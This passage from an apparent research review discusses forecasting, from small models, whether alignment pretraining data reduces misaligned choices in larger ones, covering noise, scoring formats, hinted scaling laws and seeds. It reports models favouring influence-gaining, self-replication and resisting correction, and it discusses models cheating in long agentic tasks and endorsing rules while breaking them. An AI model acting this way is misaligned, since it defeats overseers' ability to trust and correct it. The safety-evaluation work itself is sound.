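| Holds | 24.0% | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 5 points |
| Narrows | 26.4% | 0.825 | +0.041 | 1.00 | 0 points |

The ratio and the uplift can move in different directions. When the lead stays constant, the alignment data prevents a quarter of misaligned choices at every size, but the uplift halves because the control makes fewer misaligned choices. When the lead widens, the uplift still falls from 10 points to 9. A developer should decide in advance which of the two measures matters.

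The example also shows that a little noise can spoil the forecast. Neighbouring rows differ by only 2.4 points at 10^20 but lead to very different conclusions. If each rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the measured change in the ratio has an error of about 13%, which is more than the 10% difference between the cases. Telling them apart would take seven or eight runs of each version at both sizes, or a much wider range of compute. Held and colleagues interpret the sign of a slope only when the slope passes a significance test, which seems a sensible minimum here.

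In the English experiments, the gaps between regions changed when the researchers enlarged the model but stayed almost constant when they trained a 40M model on more tokens. If alignment data behaves similarly, longer runs of one small model won't reveal a gain that changes with model size.

Held and colleagues applied their method to questions about AI risk, though without adding alignment data. With more compute, models gave more probability to answers in favour of gaining influence, self-replication and self-improvement. Answers in favour of scheming or resisting correction stayed about level or became less likely, by at most 0.39 points per tenfold increase in compute. A single alignment score would average over these trends. But the changes are tiny, and models this small may barely understand the questions.

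### Scores on fixed-choice questions

Task scores change less predictably than loss as models grow. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the rest, scores were noisy, showed no trend, got worse, changed direction or jumped suddenly. Small changes in the setup also affected the trend. Scores on one test of common sense rose and fell in one study's models but improved steadily in another's.

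Rankings can still be right when the scores follow no simple curve, as long as the better corpus stays ahead.

Held and colleagues blame much of the irregularity on how researchers ask and score the questions. They compared three formats on MMLU:

| Prompt | Scored answer | Variation in loss explained by scale | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and lettered options | Letter only | 28% | 82.0% |
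| Question and lettered options | Letter and full text | 61% | 81.3% |
| Question only | Full text | 68% | 57.7% |

Scoring the full text of each option makes the results much more predictable, with almost no loss of accuracy. It's an easy change to make to an alignment test.

Predictability also varies by task. Magnusson and colleagues could rank corpora with very little compute on easy science questions, but needed almost as much as the full target run on one set of yes-or-no questions. Measuring the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy often improved the rankings. On two coding tests, it raised the share of correct comparisons between corpora from little better than chance to about 80%, but it didn't help on two maths tests.

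The most useful measures at small scale were the probability of the correct answer and the total probability of all the answers. Using these measures for alignment data would be risky. The researchers suggest that the total may reflect how much related text a model has seen, so familiar vocabulary alone could raise the aligned answer's probability. A developer can check whether the misaligned answer has become more probable too, and use the difference between the aligned and misaligned answers' probabilities as the score.

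### When small models score near zero or near chance

A model that can't do a task at all gives a forecaster nothing to extrapolate. The best recent remedy comes from van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, who make a test easier by revealing part of the solution. They then fit one law to compute and hints together. Leaving out its floor and ceiling, it is

accuracy = σ(aC + bH + c)

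where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, C is the logarithm of compute, H is the strength of the hint, and a, b and c are fitted constants. A stronger hint has the same effect as more compute. Small models score above zero with hints, which is enough to fit the law, and setting H to 0 gives the forecast for the original test.

Models trained with at most 10^20 operations were used to predict how a model with 1,000 times as much compute would score on grade-school maths problems. The larger model scored 25.9%, and the forecast was within 3 points. An ordinary scaling law's forecast was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three tests, hints reduced the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3.

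They haven't tried this on safety tests, where it is harder to choose a hint. A hint that reveals the aligned answer would measure whether the model follows hints. A better hint might explain each option's consequences without indicating which option is preferable, and the control should get the same hint.

A small model can score 50% on a two-option test, no better than guessing, for several reasons. One is that it may not understand the scenario. A developer can check this by asking factual questions about the same text, such as which option would keep the AI running. If the model can't answer them, its choices are not evidence about its values. In the shipping experiments, fine-tuning on examples that clearly favoured the charter provided a similar check, because it showed that the 4B model could apply the rules.

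Alternatively, the model may choose an answer by its position. Suppose alignment data reduces misaligned choices from 45% to 10% whenever a model responds to the content, but a small model picks the first option on 80% of questions. With each question asked in both orders, the measured uplift is only 7 points. A larger model that picks the first option on 10% of questions shows an uplift of 31.5 points, although the data has the same effect on both models when they respond to the content. Asking in both orders, as Tice and colleagues did, doesn't remove this dilution. To check for it, researchers can count how often a model chooses the same answer in both orders and report the uplift on those questions separately.

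### Repeating runs with different seeds

Random seeds set a model's starting parameters and the order of its data, and their effect can be as large as the uplift. The 27B controls in the shipping experiments differed by up to 17 points. This variation also makes forecasts less accurate. For maths hints, van Adrichem and colleagues' forecasts were off by an average of 3.3 points with several seeds at most sizes, but by 10.2 points with one seed per size.

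A developer should train the control several times before comparing anything with it. If the control runs differ from each other about as much as models trained on the candidate datasets do, the test can't rank the datasets. *Signal and Noise* supports this rule for ordinary benchmarks, where it found that the signal-to-noise ratio closely tracked whether small-scale rankings held at large scale. When the noise is too large, the developer can train with more seeds, use more questions or choose a different test, but more questions reduce only the error from sampling questions.

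### Long tasks with tools

In a long task, a small model usually fails before it has a chance to misbehave, and this can look like good behaviour. Suppose a model must complete 30 steps before it has an opportunity to cheat. Among attempts that get that far, a control model of any size cheats half the time, and a model of any size trained with alignment data cheats a tenth of the time. The table shows what a developer would measure across all attempts.

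| Success rate per step | Attempts that reach the opportunity | Control cheats | With alignment data | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.01% | 0.05 points |
| 95% | 21% | 11% | 2% | 9 points |
| 99% | 74% | 37% | 7% | 30 points |

When small models lack the skill to reach an opportunity to cheat, they look safe and the alignment data looks useless. The developer can detect this by reporting how many attempts reached the opportunity and the cheating rate among those. If almost none did, the developer can start every model from the same saved point just before the opportunity. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest giving a similar hint in such tasks by replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish. A model may act differently when it continues work it didn't do, so it would be worth comparing full attempts with attempts from the saved point, using a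 model large enough to reach the opportunity without help.

With large models, cost limits the number of attempts. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at a long cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model. A hundred attempts would cost $300,000 to $500,000, and measuring rare behaviour can take many more.

Asking a model about a rule is easier than giving it a task that tests the rule, but it can give the wrong answer. A few conflicting examples led GLM-4.5-Air to choose the cheapest crew, yet it still endorsed putting rules before profit. Researchers can check for this by asking a model whether it accepts a rule, then giving the same model short tasks in which breaking the rule is advantageous. If only the endorsements improve as models grow, they shouldn't be used to forecast actions.

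Measurements of a model's internal activations might eventually help with forecasting. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to follow one value at a time and measured how this changed their adherence to others. These changes had a correlation of 0.45 with the similarity between the models' internal activations when applying the values, but only 0.05 with the similarity between the values' written descriptions.

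The pattern of internal similarities was also much the same in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and models of 30 to 32 billion. Within each family and training method, the correlation between the two sizes was 0.87 to 0.93. A small model may therefore be a good guide to which values a larger one will treat as related. This isn't enough to forecast behaviour, because even a measurement that transfers almost perfectly between sizes is of limited use if it only moderately predicts the effects of training. The study covers fine-tuning, and nobody has shown that the same similarities predict the effects of documents in pretraining.
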